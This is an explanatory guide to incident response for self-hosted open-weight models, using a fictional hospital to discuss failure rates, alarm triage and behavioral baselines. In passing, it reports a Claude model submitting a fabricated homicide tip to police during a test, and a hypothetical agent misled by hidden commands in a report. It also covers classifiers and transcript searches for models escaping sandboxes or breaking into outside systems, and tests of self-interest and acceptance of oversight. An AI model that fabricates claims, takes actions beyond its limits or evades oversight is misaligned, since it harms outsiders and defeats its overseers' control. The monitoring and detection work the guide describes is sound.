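# Incident response for misbehaving self-hosted AI models with no vendor

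## What it means to run a model with no vendor

A self-hosted model is an AI model that an organization runs on hardware it controls. That organization, the operator, holds the model's files, settings and logs, and is responsible for what the model does. Self-hosted models usually start from open weights, which are trained parameters that a company or laboratory publishes for anyone to download and run. The publisher cannot recall or alter downloaded copies, and it seldom promises to help when one of them causes harm. Incident response means noticing harm, stopping it and restoring a safe system. Software teams have long had a supplier to call on for this work, but an operator of open weights mostly does it alone.

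Running a model with no vendor is fairly common. In a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers who add AI features to applications, 79% used open models and 51% of those users, or about 40% of the sample, ran one in production, according to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*. At most that 40% self-host, because many companies rent open models from a hosting service. On Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that routes requests to many models, open weights went from about 11% of the text volume in April 2026 to 62% in late August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Constellation expects large companies to adopt open weights faster than they start running the models themselves.

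The examples use a fictional hospital group and invented figures, though the arrangement is not unusual. The group has fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter open-weight model with a small adapter, a set of added weights that changes how the base model behaves. It runs the model at temperature 0.7, a setting that controls how random the wording is. The model drafts 20,000 replies to patients a day and can book appointments through a tool.

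### Who counts as a vendor

A vendor is an outside party with a duty to monitor, repair and support a model for its users. That duty separates a vendor from a publisher that is merely helpful. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a free tool alongside its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 so that users can check whether their own installation runs the model accurately. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says the company learned the hard way that publishing a model is "only half the battle". An operator whose copy of Kimi gives patients dangerous advice can run that tool and post a question, but it cannot insist on an answer. By this definition the operator has no vendor, even though the publisher is still operating, competent and willing to help.

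The developer of an abandoned model also has no duty to the operator, and the operator is worse off in practice because no newer version is coming and nobody who trained the model reads questions about it. It can also be hard to tell whether a model is still maintained, because operators often get the files from someone other than the original developer. Individuals and small groups adapt base models, quantize them (store their numbers with fewer bits) and redistribute them. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest public library of models, finds that these intermediaries now shape a meaningful portion of what typical users can run. A hospital may discover during an incident that its copy came from an anonymous account.

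An organization that trained its own model has no vendor either, but it has the training data, the intermediate versions and perhaps the staff who built the model, so it can investigate causes that the hospital can only guess at. Operators without a vendor must all act themselves, but they differ in how much they are able to do.

The hardest case to classify is a company that only runs open weights for customers. Its contract will typically cover availability and server security but not whether the model's medical advice is sound, so the customer has a vendor for the service but not for the model's behavior. The customer also lacks a self-hosting operator's control over the software around the weights, which the hosting company may change without the customer noticing. A contract could make the hosting company responsible for the model's behavior too, and the company would then be a full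 vendor. A useful test is therefore to check, for each incident response task, whether anyone outside the organization is obliged to do it.

### What disappears without one

Guides to incident response divide the work into similar phases under different names. An operator prepares (people, records, backups), detects the problem, contains it before knowing the cause, removes the cause, restores normal service, and learns from the incident. The US standards agency NIST (2025) ties its current guide to the six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)'s *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) matches those functions to the six steps taught by the SANS Institute, a security training body, which are nearly the same as the operator's steps above. Japan's AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book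 for AI Incident Response* (2026) groups the same work into four stages.

A vendor can help with every phase of incident response. It tests the model before release and monitors traffic from all its customers. CoSAI's framework lists vendor alerts among the ways an organization learns of problems. Those alerts are valuable because a vendor sees so many requests. A fault that affects one reply in a million would occur at the hospital about once in 50 days, while a vendor with a billion similar requests a day would see it a thousand times daily. When harm occurs, a vendor can block users, slow requests, disable features or withdraw the model, powers that Tech Policy Press (2024) calls minimal or non-existent for developers of published weights. It can then use the training data to look for the cause, release a corrected version and warn its other customers. The hospital is not entitled to any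 of this. If the publisher releases a better model, the hospital must find it, test it and retrain its adapter.

CoSAI divides responsibility between "providers" and "consumers". Providers handle the robustness of the underlying model, its safety alignment (training it to behave as intended and refuse harmful requests), server security and standard guardrails. Consumers manage prompts and context, filter at the application level, monitor compliance and detect incidents. This division works when the provider and consumer are different organizations. CoSAI counts agent developers and API hosts as providers, alongside the developers of base models. The hospital is therefore both a provider and a consumer, because it built its own booking agent and hosts its own model.

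Before release, the publisher did some of the work a provider would do, but on a different system. The hospital then added an adapter, wrote its own instructions and connected a booking tool, and nobody outside the hospital has tested that combination. The hospital is therefore responsible for robustness and alignment as well as detection.

### The parts of a configuration

People speak of "the model" misbehaving, but the output depends on a good deal besides the weights. The configuration is everything that shapes it.

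| Part | What it is | How a change can alter the output |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained parameters, 9 billion of them here | Another release, or a quantized copy, shifts the probability of every word |
| Adapter | Added weights from the operator's own training | With the wrong file, or none, the base model answers without the hospital's training |
| Tokenizer | The table that cuts text into tokens, the word pieces a model reads and writes | A mismatched version cuts the same message differently, so the model receives a different input |
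| Chat template | The markers that separate instructions, patient's message and reply | A missing marker can blur where the patient's message ends, or break tool calls |
| System prompt | Standing instructions at the head of each conversation | Deleting one line about doses removes a restriction from all 20,000 replies |
| Inference engine | The software that runs the model's arithmetic | An update can change the order of operations, hence the rounding, and tip a close choice between words |
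| Sampling settings | Temperature, cut-offs, length limits | A higher temperature favors unlikely words; a short limit can cut off a closing warning |
| Retrieved documents | Texts that the system looks up and adds to the prompt | An outdated leaflet leads to outdated advice |
| Memory | Notes that the system keeps from earlier conversations | A wrong note about an allergy returns in later replies |
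| Tools | Functions the model can call, here the booking system | A new date format can put an appointment on the wrong day |

Items in the less conspicuous rows also cause trouble. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's effort to make Kimi K2 call tools as reliably on the vLLM inference engine as on Moonshot's own service. The engineer advises users to take copies of the model with a later chat template. An operator who had recorded only the model's name could not tell these copies from the earlier ones.

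### Why a failure is a rate

Even a configuration in which nothing changes can answer the same message well at nine o'clock and badly at ten. A language model produces one token at a time. For each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the engine turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. The engine then draws a token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose a patient asks whether to take a double dose after missing one, and the only possible first words are "No" and "Yes", with "No" scoring 2 points higher. The engine draws "Yes" 12% of the time at temperature 1, about 5% at 0.7 and about 0.1% at 0.3. The rest of the reply builds on that first word, so one unlucky draw can change the whole reply.

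Output is only roughly repeatable even at temperature 0, where the engine always takes the token with the highest score. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, the same size class as the hospital's model, using five random seeds (starting points for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A second model labeled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 0.7, between 11% and 20% of the requests, depending on the model, received different labels across the five seeds. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to rounding differences on graphics processors and to inconsistency in the labeling model, which alone accounts for at least 9 of one model's 81 changed labels. The requests were benchmark requests for harmful content,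 not letters from patients, so the percentages do not carry over to the hospital, but the instability very probably does. It seems to be concentrated where the right answer is unclear. In a closer look at one of the models, 89% of copyright-related requests were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were.

Whether the model gives a certain bad answer is therefore a matter of frequency. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assigns each query an "elicitation probability", the chance that one sampled output shows the behavior. The failure rate in service is the average of that probability over the messages the model receives. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the hospital should expect an average of two bad replies a day and has an 86% chance of at least one on any given day. A trial of 1,000 replies before launch would have had about a 90% chance of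 missing the fault.

Very different faults can produce the same average failure rate. If every message carries a 1-in-10,000 risk, staff who rerun the message behind a complaint will almost certainly get a harmless reply, and may wrongly close the case. If one message in 10,000 fails every time, perhaps because it names a particular drug, the first rerun will reproduce the fault. Japan's AI Safety Institute lists low reproducibility as one reason causes are hard to find in AI systems.

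### How many clean replies are enough

Suppose the hospital checks n replies and finds no failure. The true rate p could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives a limit. A run of n independent replies with no failure has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a run would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

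The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is the "rule of three". The Canadian statistician Hanley set it out in 1983, and Eypasch recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Eypasch took published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. Depending on the series, these results were compatible with a true risk of up to 4 in 1,000 or up to 12 in 100.

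The hospital needs about 30,000 clean replies, or a day and a half of its traffic, to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, because the upper bound on the rate after n clean replies is 3/n. If one of the replies fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the hospital needs about 47,000 replies.

The day and a half doesn't include judging the replies. At a minute each, a person would need 500 hours to judge 30,000 of them. An automatic checker is faster but misses some failures. If it catches 80% of them, the hospital needs 37,500 replies with no alarm to support the same claim. The replies must also be independent and resemble real traffic. Running 300 test messages 100 times each yields 30,000 replies, but shows little about how the model would handle a different message. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the general point that a harm rate is a joint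 property of the model, the test procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling method.

Kaur's arithmetic also shows that a publisher's own test results can settle little at this scale. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts is 97% as likely to pass all 520 as a model that fails half as often, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two apart.

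Retesting after each attempted fix can also produce a false pass. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 replies, a test of 30,000 replies has a 5% chance of showing no failures. A team that keeps applying useless fixes and retesting gets a new 5% chance of a false pass each round, which adds up to about a 50% chance by the fourteenth round. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for a fixed system that stays valid however often the tester checks it, even if the tester stops because the number looks good. The bound doesn't cover repeated repairs, because each repair makes a new system.

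Unlike the rule of three, they bound the chance that the next output contains a *kind* of failure nobody has yet seen. The classic estimate for this, the Good-Turing estimator, comes from counting species. If 12 kinds of failure have each turned up exactly once in 30,000 replies, the estimated chance that the next reply shows a new kind is about 12 in 30,000. A hospital that has reduced wrong doses to below 1 in 10,000 can't tell from that how often its model makes bookings in the wrong patient's name.

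### What the operator gains

Counting failures is slow, and self-hosting gives the operator other ways to measure. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, privacy, control, and the ability to audit and modify a model drive adoption of open weights. Four advantages matter most in an incident.

The weights stay fixed until the operator replaces them, so the model that misbehaved in March is still on disk in June. The operator can also keep full logs that record the assembled prompt, settings and tool calls with each reply. CoSAI considers raw outputs essential evidence because a rerun may not reproduce them.

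Log probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. A self-hosting operator can read all of them, while a hosted service may return only a few or none. Adding them up along a sentence gives the log probability of that exact sentence in a single pass through the model. The hospital would need about a million tries on average to see a sentence with a one-in-a-million probability by sampling. Dangerous advice can be worded in many ways, though, so the probability of one sentence doesn't give the probability of the advice. Jones and colleagues still used such probabilities from 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 queries would be, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They fitted each forecast to the ten highest scores among the 900 queries, so an unlucky sample can make it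 inaccurate.

The operator can also record activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output, and check them for signs of what went wrong. The operator doesn't have to store them in advance. If the weights haven't changed and the log contains the exact tokens, the operator can run an old conversation through the model again months later and recover the activations and log probabilities for each token, up to small rounding differences.

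## What counts as an incident, and how to triage alarms

The hospital's model will write some bad replies every day, and staff can't treat each one as an emergency. They need a definition of an incident to decide when to act, and a way to rank alarms. Published definitions differ on whether someone must have been harmed and on how much an attacker's involvement matters.

### Three definitions

Japan's AI Safety Institute defines an AI incident as an event in which a system's behavior departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards, beyond the risk that society or the organization will accept. The definition doesn't require that anyone was harmed, but an operator can apply it only if a limit on acceptable risk was set beforehand. The word "unexpectedly" also fits a stochastic system poorly, because the operator already expects some bad replies. It makes sense only if it means that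 bad replies are worse or more frequent than the operator expected.

CoSAI classifies incidents instead of defining them. Its summary is broad enough to include biased decisions and harmful outputs, but the detailed chapter covers "AI security incidents" and lists 20 types. Most, such as poisoned training data, stolen weights and phishing text, involve an attacker or a malicious user. Two clear exceptions are harmless prompts that produce harmful output and an agent that takes an unexpected action, such as closing a curtain when the user says "thanks". The first step in CoSAI's triage is to confirm that the event is a security incident. A responder who took that literally could close a wrong-dose case because nobody had attacked anything.

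The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) classifies an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The research blog beSpacific quotes the list of harms: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. If the harm is only potential, the event is a hazard. In the wording that the trade body techUK reproduces, a serious hazard "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or a disaster. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, wrote the definitions to help governments use the same terms.

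Suppose the model tells a patient to take a double dose, but the patient checks with a pharmacist and doesn't take it. Under the OECD definition this is a hazard. Under the institute's definition it is an incident if the hospital tolerates no such advice. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, treats such cases as a kind of incident called "near harm". The AI system must have played an important part in events that could easily have caused harm, and something outside the system must have prevented it. The plan excludes cases where a safeguard against that harm prevented it. If the hospital had asked pharmacists to check the model's dosing advice, the double dose would not count as near harm. That exclusion seems a mistake for a hospital, because a safeguard that catches one bad reply may miss the next.

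An operator with no vendor can define an incident as behavior that has caused, or threatens to cause, more harm than the operator has agreed to tolerate, and that calls for a response. This definition combines the institute's concept of tolerance with the OECD's concept of harm. It covers cases with no attacker or injured patient, but to apply it, the operator needs to write down its limits before anything goes wrong.

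### Neighboring terms

A bad output is a single reply that is wrong or harmful. The hospital tolerates a rate of 1 in 10,000, so it expects two a day. Most of them need a correction and an apology but don't require a response team.

A defect is a flaw in the configuration, such as a system prompt from which an edit deleted the line about doses. It exists from the moment of the edit, even if the model keeps answering well for a week. Some incidents aren't caused by a single defect. Problem behavior can emerge from training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the user's situation acting together, according to Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, and an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one.

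A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm. An outdated drug leaflet in the hospital's document store is a hazard even before any patient asks about that drug.

A security breach is unauthorized access to a system or its data. It can occur without any misbehavior by the model, as when a thief copies the hospital's patient messages, and a model can give dangerous advice without a breach. When both happen together, responders may see only one at first. In one of the AI Safety Institute's hypothetical scenarios, a planning agent reads a report containing hidden commands and orders a shipment overnight. The goods are gone by the time staff notice the warehouse line running. The institute expects many AI incidents to look like ordinary security incidents until someone analyzes the cause.

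Misuse means that a user gets the model to help with harm the user intends. For example, someone might ask the hospital's model for a convincing letter to obtain opioids from another clinic. The OECD definition covers the "use" of a system as well as its malfunction, so misuse can be an incident if harm follows. Staff would respond differently than they would to a malfunction, by blocking the user and narrowing what the model will write. They would look for a fault only if the model should have refused.

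### Four hard cases

If a hospital's model stays within its limit of one harmful reply in 10,000, but one of those replies puts a patient in intensive care, the event is still an incident. The hospital set that limit for ordinary mistakes and never agreed to two such injuries a day, so it needs different limits for different degrees of harm. For the worst harms, a numerical limit is of little use because the hospital couldn't check it. By the rule of three, showing that lethal advice occurs less than once in 10 million replies would take 30 million replies without any, or about four years of traffic. It is better to treat every reply this harmful as an incident, whatever the rate.

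An error rate can also double while every error stays mild. Suppose replies with the wrong clinic opening hours go from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, or from 200 to 400 a day. Few of these mistakes would cause a harm on the OECD's list. San José's plan counts even a minor inconvenience as harm and requires staff to report falling accuracy. Under the working definition, the doubling is a minor incident if the hospital's limit for such errors is 1.5%, but not an incident if the limit is 3%. Someone should look for the cause in either case, because it may also have affected the dangerous errors, which are too rare for anyone to see the change quickly.

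A model can become unsafe without changing. Suppose the drug regulator lowers the maximum daily dose of a painkiller on Monday, and the model keeps giving advice based on the old limit. Monitoring that compares the model only with its own past will not raise an alarm. But the advice now breaks the standard, and if the bad replies exceed what the hospital tolerates, the incident starts on Monday, even if nobody notices until later. The hospital cannot use the institute's word "unexpectedly" as an excuse, because it could have known that the rule would change. Somebody on the staff has to read new rules and treat each one as a possible alarm.

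Harm may also be discovered only months later. Suppose that in March the model starts telling patients to stop their blood thinners before dental work, and in August a clinic notices several strokes. The incident began in March, although the response can start only in August. The hospital should record both dates, because the gap determines how many people it must trace, and five months of traffic is about 3 million replies. Severity depends on everyone who received the advice in that time, not only on the patients whose strokes led to the discovery.

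### Where alarms come from

Without vendor alerts, the hospital has four main sources of alarms: guard models, human reviewers, complaints and tripwires on the model's tools.

A guard model is a second model that labels messages or replies as acceptable or harmful. It can read all 20,000 replies and hold one back before the patient sees it. But it may share weaknesses with the model it checks, so a text that tricks one could also trick the other. This is presumably part of why CoSAI asks for strong security controls on any monitor that uses a language model.

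Human reviewers usually judge better but read far less. A nurse who reads 200 random replies a day sees 1% of the traffic. If two replies a day were harmful, the nurse would see one about every 50 days.

Complaints can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to check for, but only if the patient notices something is wrong. Patients will notice wrong opening hours when they find the clinic closed, but they may never notice a wrong dose stated confidently. Microsoft recommends watching for odd outputs, shifts in the confidence of safety classifiers, and spikes in user reports. Staff must also read individual complaints, because a spike only appears after many of them.

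A tripwire is a rule that raises an alarm when the model tries to use a tool in a way it never should. The hospital could set one for any booking in the name of someone other than the patient in the conversation. Such rules raise few false alarms, but they cover only what their author foresaw. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a more flexible version in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier checks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because a classifier judges each case instead of matching a fixed pattern, it will sometimes be wrong, as a guard model is.

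### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 2 of the day's 20,000 replies are harmful, and that the guard model catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 true alarms a day and 19,998 × 0.01 ≈ 200 false ones. The share of alarms that are true is

share true = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the proportion of replies that are harmful, s the proportion of harmful replies that the guard model catches, and f the proportion of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Here the result is 0.9%, or about one true alarm in 112.

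The guard model is still useful because checking its 202 alarms at a minute each takes under three and a half hours, while reading every reply would take 333 hours. But staff who find nothing in a hundred alarms may stop looking closely at the next one.

Harmless replies far outnumber harmful ones, so the false-flag rate affects the workload much more than the catch rate does. In the table below, the second check is another automatic checker that reads only what the guard model flags. It keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones.

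| Arrangement | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share true | Harmful replies missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model as above | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% | 0.2 |
| Guard model that catches 100% | 2 | 200 | 1% | 0 |
| Guard model that wrongly flags 0.1% | 1.8 | 20 | 8% | 0.2 |
| Guard model plus second check | 1.6 | 10 | 14% | 0.4 |

The second check reduces the number of alarms staff must read from 202 to about 12, but it nearly doubles the number of harmful replies that get through. The hospital can catch some of those replies by using the second check to sort the alarms, so that staff read the ones most likely to be real first and sample the rest. The 5% figure is also optimistic if both checkers make the same mistakes. For example, if both models tend to flag any mention of morphine, they will raise the same false alarms, and the second will remove few of them.

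Anthropic used two stages on a much larger scale to look for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. That scan relied on an AI agent's search and missed a set of transcripts. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed set. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. The first stage of this search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others as severe.

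Finding all four known cases is encouraging but weak evidence that the search misses few incidents. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

To find the harmful replies that a guard model misses, people also have to read replies that raised no alarm, and reading them at random is slow. Stratified sampling divides the replies into groups and samples the riskier groups more heavily. Suppose 2,000 of the day's replies mention a dose and contain 1.6 of the 2 harmful ones on average, while the other 18,000 contain 0.4. A nurse who reads 180 of the dose replies and 20 of the others each day will find a harmful reply about once a week, compared with once every 50 days if she reads 200 at random.

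The hospital can still estimate the overall rate if it weights each harmful reply by the size of its group divided by the number of replies read from that group. A harmful reply among the 180 counts as about 11 (2,000/180), and one among the 20 counts as 900. The nurse should keep reading those 20, even though they will seldom include a harmful one, because a new kind of failure might have nothing to do with doses.

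### A false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

In a test on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on random web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Anthropic noted that the page contained no description, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

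Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police nine days later, on October 7, and published a report on October 9. Detection therefore took 72 of the 81 days before the police knew.

Several possible alarms had failed. Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms, so a tripwire that enforced only the explicit bans might not have fired. The police couldn't complain because the notification email went to spam and nobody forwarded the tip to them. The evidence was in Anthropic's logs throughout, but it couldn't alert anyone until someone searched them.

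Whether the tip was an incident depends on the definition. It seems to have caused none of the harms the OECD lists, so under the OECD's definition it would be a hazard instead. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". But the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. The AI Safety Institute's definition is the best suited to this disagreement, because it covers society's risk tolerance as well as the organization's. An operator that considers only its own tolerance will underrate harm to outsiders.

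The same delay would be much worse at the hospital, where the model writes 1.44 million replies in 72 days. A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 replies would produce 144 harmful ones before anyone looked.

### Ranking alarms by severity

Suppose two alarms reach the hospital on the same morning. A nurse reading a random sample of 200 replies finds that the model told a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate every day. Arthritis patients take this drug once a week, and daily use can kill. Meanwhile, a tripwire fires because the model has put 40 appointments on the wrong day since midnight, after the booking system's date format changed.

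Many security teams would rank these alarms by their effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability: whether data leaked, whether someone altered it, and whether the system still works. A 2014 US statute, quoted by the AI Safety Institute, defines an incident as an event that jeopardizes any of these "without lawful authority" or violates law or security policy. The methotrexate reply leaked nothing, altered no record and left the server running, so it scores zero on all three. The bookings corrupted records, so they rank higher, but "without lawful authority" fits them badly because the hospital authorized the model to make bookings.

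If integrity were stretched to cover any false output, advice to take a lethal dose would count the same as a wrong opening time, because each is one false statement. Microsoft similarly says that triage loses information when harms outside the three categories are grouped under a generic label. It advises weighting severity by the field in which the model is used, the people affected and the nature of the content, as well as the number of records. It also warns that adding categories confuses staff unless their training is updated to match.

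San José's plan does account for the field, but its three levels are too coarse for a hospital. The highest level usually covers clear evidence of suspected or demonstrated harm to critical areas of life, including healthcare. Nearly everything a hospital's model does concerns healthcare, so both alarms could easily receive the highest rating. Five questions distinguish between them better.

| Question | Methotrexate reply | Wrong-day bookings |
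|---|---|---|
| How bad is one event? | Possibly fatal | Usually a wasted trip, but worse if the appointment is urgent |
| How often does it happen? | Once in 200 sampled replies; the true rate is very uncertain | 40 times since midnight |
| How many people has it reached? | One known patient, perhaps others | 40 patients, and more each hour |
| Can staff reverse it? | Only if they reach the patient in time | Yes, by phoning before the appointment |
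| Can the model act by itself? | No, the patient has to follow the advice | Yes, each booking takes effect at once |

The harm per event and the chance of reversing it should set the severity level. The rate and the number of people exposed can then raise the level, and the model's power to act determines how quickly staff must limit the model. Adding up scores would be a poor way to combine the answers, because many wasted trips could outweigh a death.

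The methotrexate reply alone is enough to classify the incident at the top level. Someone should phone the patient immediately, before anyone investigates the cause. Because the reply was found in a random sample of 200, there could be anywhere from about 3 to 550 similar replies a day. A second person should search the logs for the drug's name, which will narrow that range within minutes.

The booking errors are less severe, but they are accumulating, and staff can suspend the booking tool while the model keeps drafting replies. One named person should make these decisions. CoSAI's sample division of roles makes an incident commander accountable for declaring an incident, while engineers do the technical work. The commander should also revise the severity levels as facts come in. If one of the 40 misplaced appointments is for a patient with suspected cancer, the booking alarm moves up as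 well.

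## Behavioral baselines

A behavioral baseline is a recorded measurement of how a known configuration behaves, with its margin of error, kept for later comparison. If a model tells one patient to take methotrexate every day, the hospital needs a baseline to determine whether the model has changed or has always given such advice now and then. The baseline includes the questions, every reply, the scoring method and a full record of the configuration, because staff need all of these to repeat the measurement.

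### Baselines and their neighbors

A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed, usually public set of questions, and people mostly use it to compare models. The hospital can't use the publisher's scores for the base model as its baseline, because the publisher never tested the hospital's configuration. NIST's *New Report* (2026) also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and two models can differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second. The hospital cares about the second, because its patients' questions will differ from the benchmark's.

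Unlike a specification, a baseline records how a system actually behaves, including its faults. If the model breaks the dosing rules on 4% of hard test questions at launch, the baseline is 4%. The same result in June would show no change, even though the model still breaks the rules. If the bad advice about blood thinners starts in March and the hospital doesn't take its first baseline until April, the baseline will include the fault, and later comparisons won't reveal it.

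An acceptance test determines whether a system may go live, usually by comparing a measurement with a limit. The pass-or-fail result is a poor baseline for judging whether the model has changed. Suppose the hospital requires 30,000 replies without a failure, and the model fails once in 30,000 replies on average. The model will pass 37% of the time, so if it passes in January, it is quite likely to fail in June even if it hasn't changed.

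The hospital's daily logs can't replace a baseline, because the questions people ask change over time. In flu season more parents ask about children's doses, and dosing errors rise even if the model hasn't changed. A baseline keeps the questions fixed, so a difference in the replies points to a change in the system.

### Why a baseline needs a margin of error

If operators check an update by asking the model the same question before and after it, the two answers may differ by chance alone. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore draws many answers from each version and tests whether answers differ more between the versions than within a single version.

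Chance alone can cause large differences between runs of the same model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran an unchanged 7-billion-parameter model twice on 40 hard math and programming tasks at temperature 0.7. On nine of the tasks, one run succeeded and the other failed. An engineer who had updated the inference engine between the runs might have blamed the update for these differences.

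Larger samples reduce noise, but staff still need to know how much remains. Suppose 6 of 200 test replies are unsafe in March and 12 of 200 in June. The rate seems to have doubled, from 3% to 6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from −1 to +7 percentage points. The model may be unchanged or much worse, and a baseline that records only "3%" isn't enough to tell which.

### How Kaplan's instrument works

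In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan adapted this earlier work to detect changes in a model's dispositions, which are its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways. Kaplan fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with small adapters and ran them at temperature 0.7, so the setup closely resembles the hospital's.

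The basic unit is a stem, a question that tests one disposition, such as whether the model would accept being stopped by its operator. Another model writes six paraphrases of each stem. Kaplan used 30 stems (180 paraphrases) to test self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task needs, and another 30 stems to test acceptance of oversight. A third set had 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without paraphrases. A separate model labels each reply as aligned or not. For self-interest, a reply counts as aligned only if it declines the extra resource, so a hedge does not count.

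The comparison is paired, which means that both versions of a model answer the same paraphrases and Kaplan subtracts one result from the other question by question. A difficult question lowers both results, so its difficulty mostly drops out of the difference. With n stems, the calculation is roughly:

drift = average over the stems of (aligned share after − aligned share before)

standard error ≈ s / √n

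Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between stems. To get the margin of error, Kaplan resamples the stems by computer, drawing 30 at random from the original 30, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the drift each time. The middle 95% of 10,000 such results form the confidence interval.

Kaplan resamples whole stems because answers to paraphrases of one question tend to agree. In the experiments, this agreement multiplied the variance by up to three, so 180 replies could carry as little information as 60 independent ones. Treating all 180 as independent would make the margin of error too small by a factor of up to 1.7.

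The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that the test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × s / √n

A measured drift must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero before its 95% interval excludes zero. By chance, the measured drift falls short of the true drift by more than 0.84 standard errors 20% of the time, so the true drift must be 2.8 standard errors to be detected 80% of the time. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of stems, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many stems. If 30 stems can detect a drift of 8 points, detecting 4 points takes 120 stems and detecting 2 points takes 480.

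Kaplan also runs a null test by having each version answer every paraphrase twice and comparing the two sets of answers. Both sets come from the same model, so the true difference is zero and any measured difference is noise. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases for self-interest, matching the 5% expected by chance. It excluded zero in 1 of 40 cases for oversight and in none for harmful requests.

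A null test can show that the margin of error is about right, but not that the labels are correct, because a biased judge would treat both sets of answers alike. The test also misses differences between machines. When Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on different servers, the results varied by up to about 3 points.

### What the instrument could detect

The minimum detectable drift varied by model and disposition. The table gives its range, in percentage points, over two comparisons per row.

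| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

With reasoning on, Qwen writes out its thinking before it answers. In this mode, it gave the aligned answer on self-interest about 95% of the time, which left little room for variation, so small changes stood out. Llama gave the aligned answer only about 63% of the time and varied much more. The harmful requests were the least sensitive test because there were only 35 of them, each with a single wording. A hospital that relied on such a set could miss a 10-point fall in refusals.

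Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. The labeling model accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons that Kaplan broke down, so adding stems would improve precision much more than using a better labeling model.

### Why the reasoning setting belongs in the baseline

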